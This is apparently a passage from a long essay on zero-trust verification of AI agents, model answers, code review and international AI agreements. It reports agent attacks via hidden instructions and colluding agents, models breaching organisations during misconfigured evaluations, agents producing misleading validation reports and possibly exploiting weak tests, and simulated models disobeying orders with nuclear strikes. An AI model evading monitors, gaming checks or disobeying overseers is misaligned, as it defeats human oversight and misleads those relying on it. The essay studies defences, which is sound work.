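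For larger actions, it matters what the approver sees, because the agent's own summary of a payment may leave out the part that an attacker has changed. In SUDP, a system the survey also covers, the user approves a standard description of the exact operation, and a separate component that holds the login details carries out only that operation. If the traveller approves a payment of 380 euros to the airline, the agent can't use her approval to pay anyone else.

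### Isolation and attestation

Isolated execution protects a company only if the environment really is isolated. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and testers may allow actions in an isolated environment that they would not allow outside it. If they do so because they believe the environment is closed, they are relying on implicit trust. Under a zero-trust approach, testers would check the boundary before each test, for example by trying to reach an outside address, and every outgoing connection would still require authorisation.

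Attestation, usually a signed statement of which software is running on which machine, can provide some of the missing evidence. A company could require one before it gives an agent any keys. But an agent that passes this check can still follow an instruction hidden in a document.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from software to behaviour. Its system, AEGIS, is for supercomputers, where many research groups share files and machines. An agent there usually has all the permissions of the scientist who started it, including access to projects unrelated to its task.

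Before the agent starts, AEGIS receives a profile of the folders, network addresses, tools and amounts of data that the task allows. A monitor in the operating system then records which files the agent opens, which programs it starts and where it connects. Every second, the monitor sends a signed report to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also compares agents with each other and can raise an alert when one agent writes a file and another soon reads it. Depending on the violation, AEGIS can slow the job down, cut off its access to files, suspend it or end it. The reports come from the operating system, not the agent, so they count as verification as long as nobody has tampered with the operating system.

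Li and colleagues tried four attacks on one machine: instructions hidden in shared data, instructions left by another user's job, a compromised tool, and two agents working together to leak data. AEGIS caught each attack in all three attempts, typically after half a second. By then, between 50 and 519 bytes had leaked, which is very little compared with a genetic dataset but more than enough for a password.

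AEGIS works like a very frequent inspection, which limits the damage from a violation but does not prevent the violation itself. With reports every ten seconds, detection took about five seconds.

Four attacks are too few to estimate how many others AEGIS would miss. A system that missed half of all attack types would have about a 6 per cent chance of catching all four chosen at random. In a separate simulation, Li and colleagues switched off one of four specialised checks at a time, and each time one attack got through. With only its basic folder rules, AEGIS caught none of the four. This suggests that an attack unlike these four might need a check that AEGIS doesn't have.

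The system also raised no alarm during 42 harmless actions. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 7 per cent, or 70 false alarms a day for an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is only as good as the profile. A language model can draft the profile from the task description, but they recommend that a person review the draft where security matters most.

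### Logs and revocation

After an incident, investigators need to know which agent did what and who gave it the task. This is difficult when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose the traveller's agent hands the hotel booking to an agent at another company, and her passport number later appears in a message to a third company. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes signed records that would show which company released the exact text of that message and whether the first company authorised the handover.

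The paper compares several ways to keep such records. In the simpler ones, only the company that receives a task signs the record of the handover, so anyone who steals that company's key could forge a record. If both companies have to sign, the thief needs both keys. Even genuine records do not show that an agent behaved well, and the paper claims only that they help people investigate and withdraw the right permissions.

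Permissions are harder to withdraw when agents delegate tasks in a chain. Suppose agent A gives a task to agent B, which gives part of it to agent C, and C may read and change a file. A monitor then reports that an attacker has taken over A. C's token is still valid, so a check that looked only at C would let it continue. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) distinguishes the authority C received from the part it may use at the moment. The usable part can shrink when something goes wrong elsewhere in the chain, but it can never exceed what C received. In the paper's example, C can still read the file but can no longer change it.

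Warnings also travel in the other direction. If C reads a malicious web page, the system restricts that branch of the work and reassesses what B may do with C's results, while unrelated tasks continue. If the system needs a current report on A and can't get one, it refuses the change. This is cautious, but it lets a broken monitor stop legitimate work. Khan and Syed derive these outcomes from formal rules and have not measured them in a running system. Their model also relies on something else to detect that A has been compromised.

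Revocation has to apply to work already under way. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may continue a delegated task after the original plan has changed, and that a message may still be waiting to go out after someone has withdrawn approval for it. If a payment's confirmation gets lost, the agent may try again and pay twice. Revoking a token stops the next tool call but can't recover money already sent. A company could hold each large refund for an hour before sending it, so that it can still be cancelled.

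## Checking a model's answers before relying on them

A model's answer does no harm until someone acts on it, so there is time to check it first. Suppose an importer asks a model which customs code applies to each of her shipments. Under "trust, but verify", she puts the codes on her forms and has a customs adviser check a random sample later. She can then use standard sampling statistics to estimate how many of the unchecked codes are wrong. Under zero trust, no code goes on a form until it has passed a check, whichever model gave it.

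Zero trust is harder to apply to a model's answers than to its tool calls, because a gateway can check a refund against a fixed limit but has no comparable rule for telling whether an answer is true. The available checks depend on the kind of answer.

### How far anyone can check an answer

A machine can check some answers completely. The clearest case is a formal proof, written in a language exact enough for a program to test whether each step follows from the earlier ones. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. The check shows that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, though the reader may have had a slightly different conclusion in mind.

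Other answers allow a partial check. Code often comes with tests, but these cover only the cases somebody thought of. A program that calculates customs duty might pass 200 tests and still fail on 29 February. A reader can look up a quotation in its source within a minute, but checking whether it represents the source fairly takes much more reading, and the source itself may be wrong.

People can check forecasts and strategic advice only by using their own judgement or waiting to see what happens. If a model puts the chance of a port strike next spring at 30 per cent, an importer has to wait until spring, and even then she can learn little from one outcome about whether 30 per cent was a good estimate. If it advises her to open a second warehouse and she does, she will never see how the business would have done without it. If she asks a second model, it may give the same answer only because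 it was trained on the same material.

Suppose a model advises a business owner to sign a ten-year lease on a warehouse. Taken literally, zero trust would forbid her to use such advice at all. It is more practical to check the facts and figures in it and limit how much depends on the rest, for example by renting the warehouse for three months before signing the lease.

Checking an answer often takes much less work than producing it. A person looking for two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 may have to try dozens of divisions, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. This advantage can disappear when a model answers that something does not exist. If it tells the importer that a contract has no clause allowing price increases, she may have to read the whole contract to be sure. Checking is also difficult when an answer is long and badly explained, or when only a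 few experts can judge it.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, only the errors it misses do damage, so the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The check therefore saves *p* × *d* × *L* on average, and it pays when

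cost of the check < *p* × *d* × *L*

Suppose the model gets 2 per cent of customs codes wrong, an adviser finds 90 per cent of those errors, and each wrong code costs $5,000 in penalties. The adviser's check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.90 × $5,000 = $90 per code, so the importer should pay for it only if the fee is less than that.

This assumes that the adviser never rejects a correct code. If he wrongly rejects 5 per cent of them and each mistake costs $200 to sort out, the check's value falls by 0.98 × 0.05 × $200, or about $10, to $80.

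If all her shipments were alike, under the rule she would check every code or none. She would still have reason to check a sample, because she doesn't know *p*. At $150 a check, checking one code in 20 costs an average of $7.50 per shipment. If the sample showed that the error rate had risen to 10 per cent, each check would be worth $450 and she should check every code. For a shipment where a mistake would cost $100,000, a check is worth $1,800 even at the old error rate.

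The value of *d* is harder to estimate, and it falls when wrong answers are persuasive. Reviewers often notice errors through signs such as a muddled explanation or a missing source. A model that writes well leaves fewer of these signs, so its wrong answers look much like its right ones. Training can make this worse, because if developers reward a model for answers that reviewers approve, they also reward the errors that reviewers miss.

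If *d* drops from 90 to 30 per cent, the adviser's check is worth only $30, even though the model's error rate and the penalties are unchanged. The importer would do better to change the check than to stop checking. For instance, the adviser could choose a code before he sees the model's answer, so that a persuasive explanation cannot influence him.

Even experts can find wrong answers credible at first. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge in which AI systems tried to prove ten research-level results. Scientific American reported that experts soon questioned several solutions that had initially looked credible, and that proper vetting would take days. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

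### Zero trust for formal proofs

Many of the most useful answers in computer security are negative, such as "no attack path exists." Analysts often get them from solvers, programs that search for values that meet a set of conditions. Anyone can test the values a solver finds, but a negative answer provides no values to test.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, November 2026) describes a way to check negative answers. Its main example is Verus, a tool that checks programs against a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. Verus translates the program and specification into logical queries and sends them to a solver called z3. It accepts the program if z3 returns a negative answer, meaning it found no case that breaks the specification. An error in z3 or in the translation can therefore get a faulty program accepted. Researchers have found dozens of such errors in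 z3, and training that rewards an AI agent for passing Verus could teach it to exploit them.

Philipp used AI agents, most of them running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to modify z3 so that it writes a certificate for each negative answer. A certificate is a list of steps that a checker can follow. Take two switches, x and y, and four conditions:

1. x is on or y is on.
2. x is on or y is off.
3. x is off or y is on.
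4. x is off or y is off.

The solver reports that no setting meets all four conditions. The certificate needs two steps. First, x must be on, because otherwise conditions 1 and 2 would require y to be both on and off. Second, x cannot be on, because conditions 3 and 4 would then require y to be both on and off. Each step lists the conditions it uses, so the checker doesn't have to search. It could try all four settings of two switches, but 100 switches have more than 10^30 settings.

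The agents also wrote the checkers, two for most types of certificate. One came from Isabelle, a proof assistant with a small core program that checks every proof. The other was much faster, and the agents verified it with Verus. A solver's answer counted only if a verified checker accepted its certificate.

Philipp treated the agents, the solvers, the certificates and the last step of Verus's translation as untrusted. An agent's report on its own work did not count as evidence, so a separate agent reran the tests from a clean start. A person reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. Each result came with a list of what its users still have to trust, including Isabelle's core, the compilers, the earlier steps of Verus's translation and the specifications.

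The system certified all 3,726 queries that Verus produced for 20 software packages. In a separate test on clingo, a solver for a different type of logic problem, both checkers accepted proofs from 15,662 of 15,693 runs, and the other 31 runs produced no valid proof. Checking the Verus queries took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as Verus had taken to verify the packages. The larger saving was in human time, because a person had to review about 5,100 lines of specifications rather than the roughly 132,000 lines of proofs and verified code that the agents wrote.

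The perfect score on the Verus queries is weaker evidence than it seems. Three of the packages were the checkers themselves, and the other 17 were examples that Philipp or an agent had written. Other people's code may use features that the checkers do not support.

The specification for the last step of the translation failed four of its six independent reviews. Each time, the agents' own validation program had reported complete success. In the fourth review, the reviewer constructed a false proof that the system reported as certified. Philipp concluded that agents produce plausible evidence for incorrect work, and that only checks they cannot influence count as evidence. He couldn't tell whether the agents had made honest mistakes or exploited weak tests. Nearly all of them used the same model, so the reviewing agents may also have shared some blind spots with the agents whose work they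 reviewed.

When Philipp planted defects in the system to test it, the verified checkers rejected every false proof. The ordinary software that protected the specifications and looked for shortcuts missed some defects, and he then fixed the gaps. A checker or a specification can also be wrong. An existing proof checker accepted a false proof because it read −010 as −8, and a published standard that Philipp relied on had a misplaced parenthesis.

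### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians can have a computer check each step of a model's proof if the proof is written in the language Lean. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten long-standing problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with complete Lean proofs.

The next release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model produced them during an evaluation that gave it about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI said that some of the others could contain errors.

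When a result has a Lean proof, a mathematician can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript and whether the result is new or important. Without one, someone has to follow the whole argument. The average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that expert review of a major result usually takes months or years. Checking these proofs can therefore take far longer than producing them.

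Poor writing adds to the work of checking a model's answer. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. The company also revised 14 others. Reports disagree about who found the problem. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. OpenAI withdrew or revised about 2 per cent of the collection, but that figure doesn't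 measure the error rate, because some revisions only clarified the text or updated a citation, and a few days are too short to find every mistake in 722 papers.

The outside checks reported in the news up to late November covered only parts of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory. He thought seven were relevant and found that only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried most about results without a Lean proof.

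Even a result with a Lean proof may need another check. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, together with Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later found that the code does not correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch therefore probably does not invalidate the result, but a mathematician who borrows a step from the paper may be using one that Lean never checked.

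OpenAI was more cautious with a result it announced on 26 October about Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the foundation of particle physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Withholding the proof stops others from building on it if it is faulty, but also from checking it, so for now they have only OpenAI's claim.

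### Code review when output doubles

Software companies have long combined tests with code review, in which another developer reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied how review changed at a medium-sized software company where AI tools greatly increased the number of changes. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year, measured in completed changes per person. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

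The company reached its target after ten months. The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
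| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of changes with no human review rose more than the percentages suggest, because the total number of changes also grew. At the start, about 11 of every 100 changes had no human review. By the end, there were 310 changes for every original 100, and 32 per cent of those, or about 99, had no human review, nine times as many as at the start. People also reviewed more changes than before, but most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment.

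He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed about the same, and changes written with AI were no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature. This is somewhat reassuring, but these measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain, and the researchers could not rule out either problem. They also studied only one company, which had a generous budget for AI tools and many new projects, so they regard the productivity gain as an upper bound rather than a typical result.

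Whether AI review can replace the missing human review depends on which errors it finds. Suppose a human reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors and an AI reviewer 40 per cent. If their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.6, or 76 per cent. If the AI reviewer finds only errors that the person would also find, together they still catch 60 per cent, and replacing the person with the AI reviewer lowers that to 40. The AI reviewer may still be worth using because it costs so little, but the company would need to measure its detection rate before letting it replace people.

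AI reviewers also produce more answers to check. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89 per cent of developers said they check whether AI comments on a change are valid. The survey and interviews did not support the idea that AI review solves the problem of handling more changes. People may also skip checks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people typically reviewed AI-written changes to open-source AI projects less often than other changes, though the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

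He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. The cost rule can help with that decision, but when reviewers are short of time, it is more useful to compare how much expected loss each minute of review prevents. Suppose a change to the payment system has a 2 per cent chance of a $50,000 error, and a 30-minute review would find the error 60 per cent of the time. The review saves $600 on average, or $20 a minute. A change to a help page might have a 5 per cent chance of a $100 error, which a three-minute review would find 90 per cent of the time. That review saves $4.50 on average, or $1.50 a minute. A reviewer who clears the short changes first may never get to the payment system, where each minute of review prevents more loss.

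## Verifying what developers and states say about their AI

An importer who doubts the customs codes a model gives her can ask an adviser to check them. She can do much less to check the developer's statement that the model passed its safety tests, because the developer ran the tests on its own computers and keeps the records. Verification here means checking an organisation's claims about its own AI, much like checking the Soviet Union's claims about its own missiles.

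The claims that matter most are about:

- how much computing power someone used, for example that a training run stayed below an agreed limit
- which model a developer trained or deployed, for example that customers get the version that went through the tests
- which safety tests the developer ran, and with what results.

An honest answer to one of these questions can still mislead. A company might report excellent results for one version of a model and sell a later version that nobody tested. A state might describe one training run accurately and fail to disclose another in a different city.

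### Six layers of checks

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues looked at how rival states could check such claims. They considered only work large enough to occupy thousands of specialised AI chips for several months.

Suppose two states agree that neither will release a large model until tests show that it gives little help to people who want to build biological weapons. An inspector would have to confirm that the declared training run produced the model, that the model passed the tests, that the inspected state's known data centres ran no other large jobs, and that the state had no secret ones.

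Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. They think each layer, if fully developed, could do all four tasks alone, so the others would be a safeguard.

| Layer | What checkers observe | Who could falsify it | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of what each chip ran | A chip supplier, or an operator who disguises the code | Some versions are common, but none is yet secure enough against a determined state |
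| Network taps | Data that chips send each other | An operator who disguises the traffic, or whoever builds the tap | Needs research; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Physical measurements such as power use | An operator who tampers with meters or prepares misleading code and data | Needs research and separate, secure computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | A state that silences staff or tells very few of them | Could start soon; effect uncertain |
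| Interviews | Answers from staff, and contradictions between them | Staff who lie well | Could start soon; effect uncertain |
| National intelligence | Information from spies, intercepted messages and hacking | A target that plants false evidence, or an agency that misreports what it found | In use already; hard for third parties to check |

Security features in the chips could give the most complete record. For each job, a chip could issue an attestation that includes a fingerprint of the model, a short number computed from the whole file that changes if even a small part of the file changes. An inspector could therefore confirm, without seeing the model itself, that the model serving customers is the one that passed the tests. But a chip altered in the factory could sign false logs, and how to check that a finished chip matches its design is one of the open problems Baker and colleagues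 list.

Network taps require less trust in the chips themselves. Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, and a device on the cables between them can copy the traffic for analysis. Inspectors could fit some taps to existing data centres, but they still lack a reliable way to show from the traffic that the chips did only the declared job.

Sensors make it possible to compare declared computing with estimated use. A hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips running for 100 days has a capacity of one million chip-days. The state declares a training run of 600,000 chip-days and says the chips were otherwise idle. If power meter readings suggest 850,000 chip-days of work, 250,000 are unexplained, which may be enough to train a second model.

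The state could try to hide the difference by claiming that the declared run took 850,000 chip-days. Inspectors would check this claim by repeating parts of the run on computers that both sides have secured. They would start from a saved snapshot of the model, use the same data, and see whether they reach the next snapshot with the declared amount of computing. If the run has 1,000 stretches between snapshots and the state has exaggerated 300 of them, repeating 20 at random will almost certainly expose it. The same sample would have only a 2 per cent chance of including a single stretch into which the state had slipped forbidden training data. The method is therefore much better at finding a large diversion of computing power than a small change in what a model learned.

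The layers that rely on people need less new technology. Whether they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. If 50 employees know about a secret training run and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is about 64 per cent. If only ten know, it is about 18 per cent. A large training run is hard to staff with ten people, but AI agents may make this easier by doing more of the work.

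Six layers of verification can look safer than they are. If each independently had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 98 per cent of the time. But if the three technical layers all relied on the same register of chips, and the state had kept some chips off it, only the other three layers could find those chips. The chance of catching the violation would then fall to 88 per cent. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", and the chance of catching a violation depends heavily on how independent they are.

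The checks can also do damage. Inspectors might steal a model, and a device that can switch off another country's chips gives whoever controls it a great deal of power. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

They found a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identified, but they expect states could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research makes substantial progress. Their working paper also hasn't been formally peer reviewed, and nobody has yet built or attacked many of the devices it describes.

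### What nuclear verification suggests for chips

That paper's lead author, Mauricio Baker, had already studied how well verification worked for nuclear weapons in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The study covered treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties that limited American and Soviet or Russian forces, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations.

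That record is encouraging, but it covers few cases. If "a few" means three, a system that missed 63 per cent of violations would have a 5 per cent chance of catching all three. The record also leaves out any violation that nobody discovered. One of the known attempts involved a banned type of missile, probably Russia's 9M729. American intelligence probably deserves more credit for detecting it than the INF inspectors, whose visits had already ended.

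The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) originally concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and it repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to give the IAEA more power to visit suspicious sites. An AI agreement that put excellent monitoring devices in declared data centres but did little to look for undeclared ones would repeat this mistake.

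Baker then asked whether states could verify rules on training large models through mechanisms built into the chips. He expected three main obstacles: fear of espionage, cost, and the lack of any precedent or legal authority for such inspections. He concluded that substantial preparation could reduce each obstacle to a level that states had already managed with nuclear weapons. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them, and governments would have to set up a limited system that they could expand later.

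Baker's comparison between AI and nuclear secrecy is fairly persuasive. States may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all of them have told inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the two superpowers exchanged the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. His comparison on cost is weaker, because it rests on rough estimates and because he thought states would probably accept less expense for AI as long as they gave AI security a fairly low priority.

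### A missile and a model

INF Treaty inspectors could count missiles, but inspectors can't count copies of an AI model the same way, because anyone with access to the model's file can copy it to another computer without changing the original. Most verification proposals therefore rely on counting chips instead. Nuclear inspectors similarly track uranium and plutonium, because getting weapon-grade material is the hardest step in making a bomb.

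Chips are harder to track than uranium and plutonium, which emit radiation, because a chip in a warehouse gives off nothing that would identify it from a distance. Counting chips also provides little information about a model that already exists, since running one copy of a large model takes far fewer chips than training it.

Models are also easier than missiles to change without anyone noticing. INF inspectors could use the same missile measurements for years, but a developer can retrain a model overnight to stop refusing dangerous requests without changing the file's size. Comparing fingerprints of the old and new files would show that something had changed, but not whether the developer had corrected a spelling mistake or given the model a new ability to attack computer networks.

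Inspecting an AI model also puts more at risk than inspecting a missile. An American inspector could not acquire a Soviet missile by measuring its canister, but an inspector who obtains a model's file has the whole product, and a rival could start using it the same day. Baker and colleagues therefore rely heavily on methods that let inspectors check claims without seeing the model, the code or the training data.

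The remaining difference is how much time there is to respond to a violation. A missile force takes years to build, which gives the other side the time Nitze's standard required. Training a large model takes months, so inspectors who find a forbidden run halfway through can still ask for it to stop. Once someone has copied or published the finished model, inspectors can't get it back. A check before release is therefore much more useful than an inspection afterwards, which brings an AI agreement closer to zero trust than the INF Treaty was.

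Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that even if inspectors could identify every model, they would still be unable to show in advance whether an AI system will do harm. The neutron test gave a physical measurement that trained experts could compare with an agreed standard, and there is no comparable test for AI. Researchers are studying what happens inside models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts generally accept as conclusive.

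In a 2024 study, researchers had five language models play the leaders of countries in simulated international crises, with options ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated the conflicts, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that some disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

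Those models are old now, and a game with invented countries may be a poor guide to how an army would use them. The rarity of the worst choices still matters for verification, because an inspector who ran 50 simulated crises without a nuclear strike could conclude only that the model would launch one in fewer than about 6 per cent of similar crises. Both sides could agree on which model they had examined and still disagree about whether it was safe.

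Baker and colleagues accept a version of this limit. Verification can show that a model scored below an agreed level on an agreed test, but someone still has to work out whether the test measures the danger the two states are worried about.

### Whether verification has to wait for trust

In 2026, David Sacks, an investor whom Trump chose as his AI adviser after the 2024 election, said of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". If he is right, the US can't apply Reagan's maxim to China, and an agreement would restrain only the side that kept it.

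The claim about verification has a lot of support. States could probably defeat the current technical layers of verification, and hidden data centres and unnoticed copies of models are real problems. Fujimoto and Benz repeat an argument by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments ran the nuclear programmes, and that AI may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. A treaty that took five years to write might regulate systems that nobody builds any more.

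The competition also raises the reward for cheating. Suppose a government values a secret lead in AI at 4 and expects to lose only 1 if caught. By the threshold from inspection theory, deterring that government would take a detection probability above 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent, which nobody can promise with today's methods.

The objection is weaker, however, when it concerns trust. The INF Treaty required reliance but not trust. Governments mostly want verification for dealings with states they distrust, so a lack of trust is a poor reason not to develop it.

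Researchers who favour starting now also argue that verification can be useful before it is complete. Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA's inspections began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones. Baker proposes building an incomplete system for AI now, with legal powers that would let governments close the gaps quickly if a crisis made them willing to. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start while engineers work on the chips.

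An incomplete verification system can create false confidence, as it did in Iraq. It is safest for modest commitments, where there is little to gain from cheating. If a government gains 1 by hiding a serious accident and loses 4 if exposed, a detection probability of just over 20 per cent is enough to deter it. The same checks would be far too weak for a ban on training larger models. Sacks's objection is therefore strong against an ambitious treaty in 2026, but much weaker against small agreements and research that would make larger ones possible.

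Some parts of a verification system don't need the other side's consent. Lianhe Zaobao's *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触* reported in December 2026 that members of the US Congress wanted to require location tracking in advanced chips that the United States lets companies export to China. This would help show where the chips are, but not how they are used. It would also miss chips that China makes itself. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they were allowed to buy, because they were trying to develop their own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

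A government that wants to keep its lead in AI may refuse limits even if it could check compliance perfectly. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that when Trump agreed to an incident channel with China in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted the United States to stay ahead.

### What companies have promised

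On 29 September 2026, Trump and leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for advanced AI. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) quotes Trump calling it "morally binding".

Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* gives the deadlines that the White House later announced for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX:

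| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how it will introduce controls, including ones to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review whether the company is keeping to the accord |

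The auditor is the only outsider on this list. An internal team and a board committee may well improve safety, but what they tell the public is still the company's own claim. Even the auditor's report would be fairly weak evidence if the company chose which models and records the auditor saw. It would be stronger if the auditor could pick records at random, keep copies and publish bad findings without the company's permission. The company also hires the auditor, who may be reluctant to lose a good client. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they can face legal penalties for a false report.

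Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he also called for companies to coordinate the pace of development and for governments to cooperate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

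An embedded evaluator could learn things that an annual audit would miss. For example, she might see that the company changed a model after testing it and released it without repeating the tests. The American inspectors at Votkinsk had a similar advantage over visiting teams, because they were at the gate every day. But a treaty gave those inspectors the right to be there, and they didn't work for the country they were inspecting. An evaluator who depends on the company for her access can lose it by asking unwelcome questions, so it matters a great deal whether the company can dismiss her and whom she can tell if it does.

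These arrangements also apply only to companies that volunteered. They give China no direct evidence about American AI, although foreign governments might eventually take a reputable auditor's reports seriously.

### The US–China dialogue

China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI as part of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House said the next meeting would take place by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

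InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had given no starting date for the channel and had not explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country.

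Neither government has published a way to check the reports sent through the channel. When one side reported a missile movement under the INF Treaty, the other might be able to check it by satellite. If China reported that an AI agent had accidentally attacked an American hospital, the United States could examine the hospital's computers but not the Chinese laboratory where the agent came from. If a year passed without any reports, neither government could tell whether the other had no incidents to report or had withheld them.

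The channel could still be useful. A government whose power grid suddenly fails would want to know within minutes whether it is under attack, and a warning might make it hesitate before retaliating. Neither side wants a war, so both have some reason to be honest in such a case. They have much less reason to be honest about an accident that would reveal a secret model.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include sharing good practices for testing advanced models before release. The two sides can compare methods without revealing their results. In a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would at least give them a specific commitment to check.

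It is not clear whether the meeting due by November took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had confirmed it for 27 November, but by early December there seemed to be no public report that they had held or cancelled it. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November, but that leaders' meeting was separate from the scheduled dialogue.

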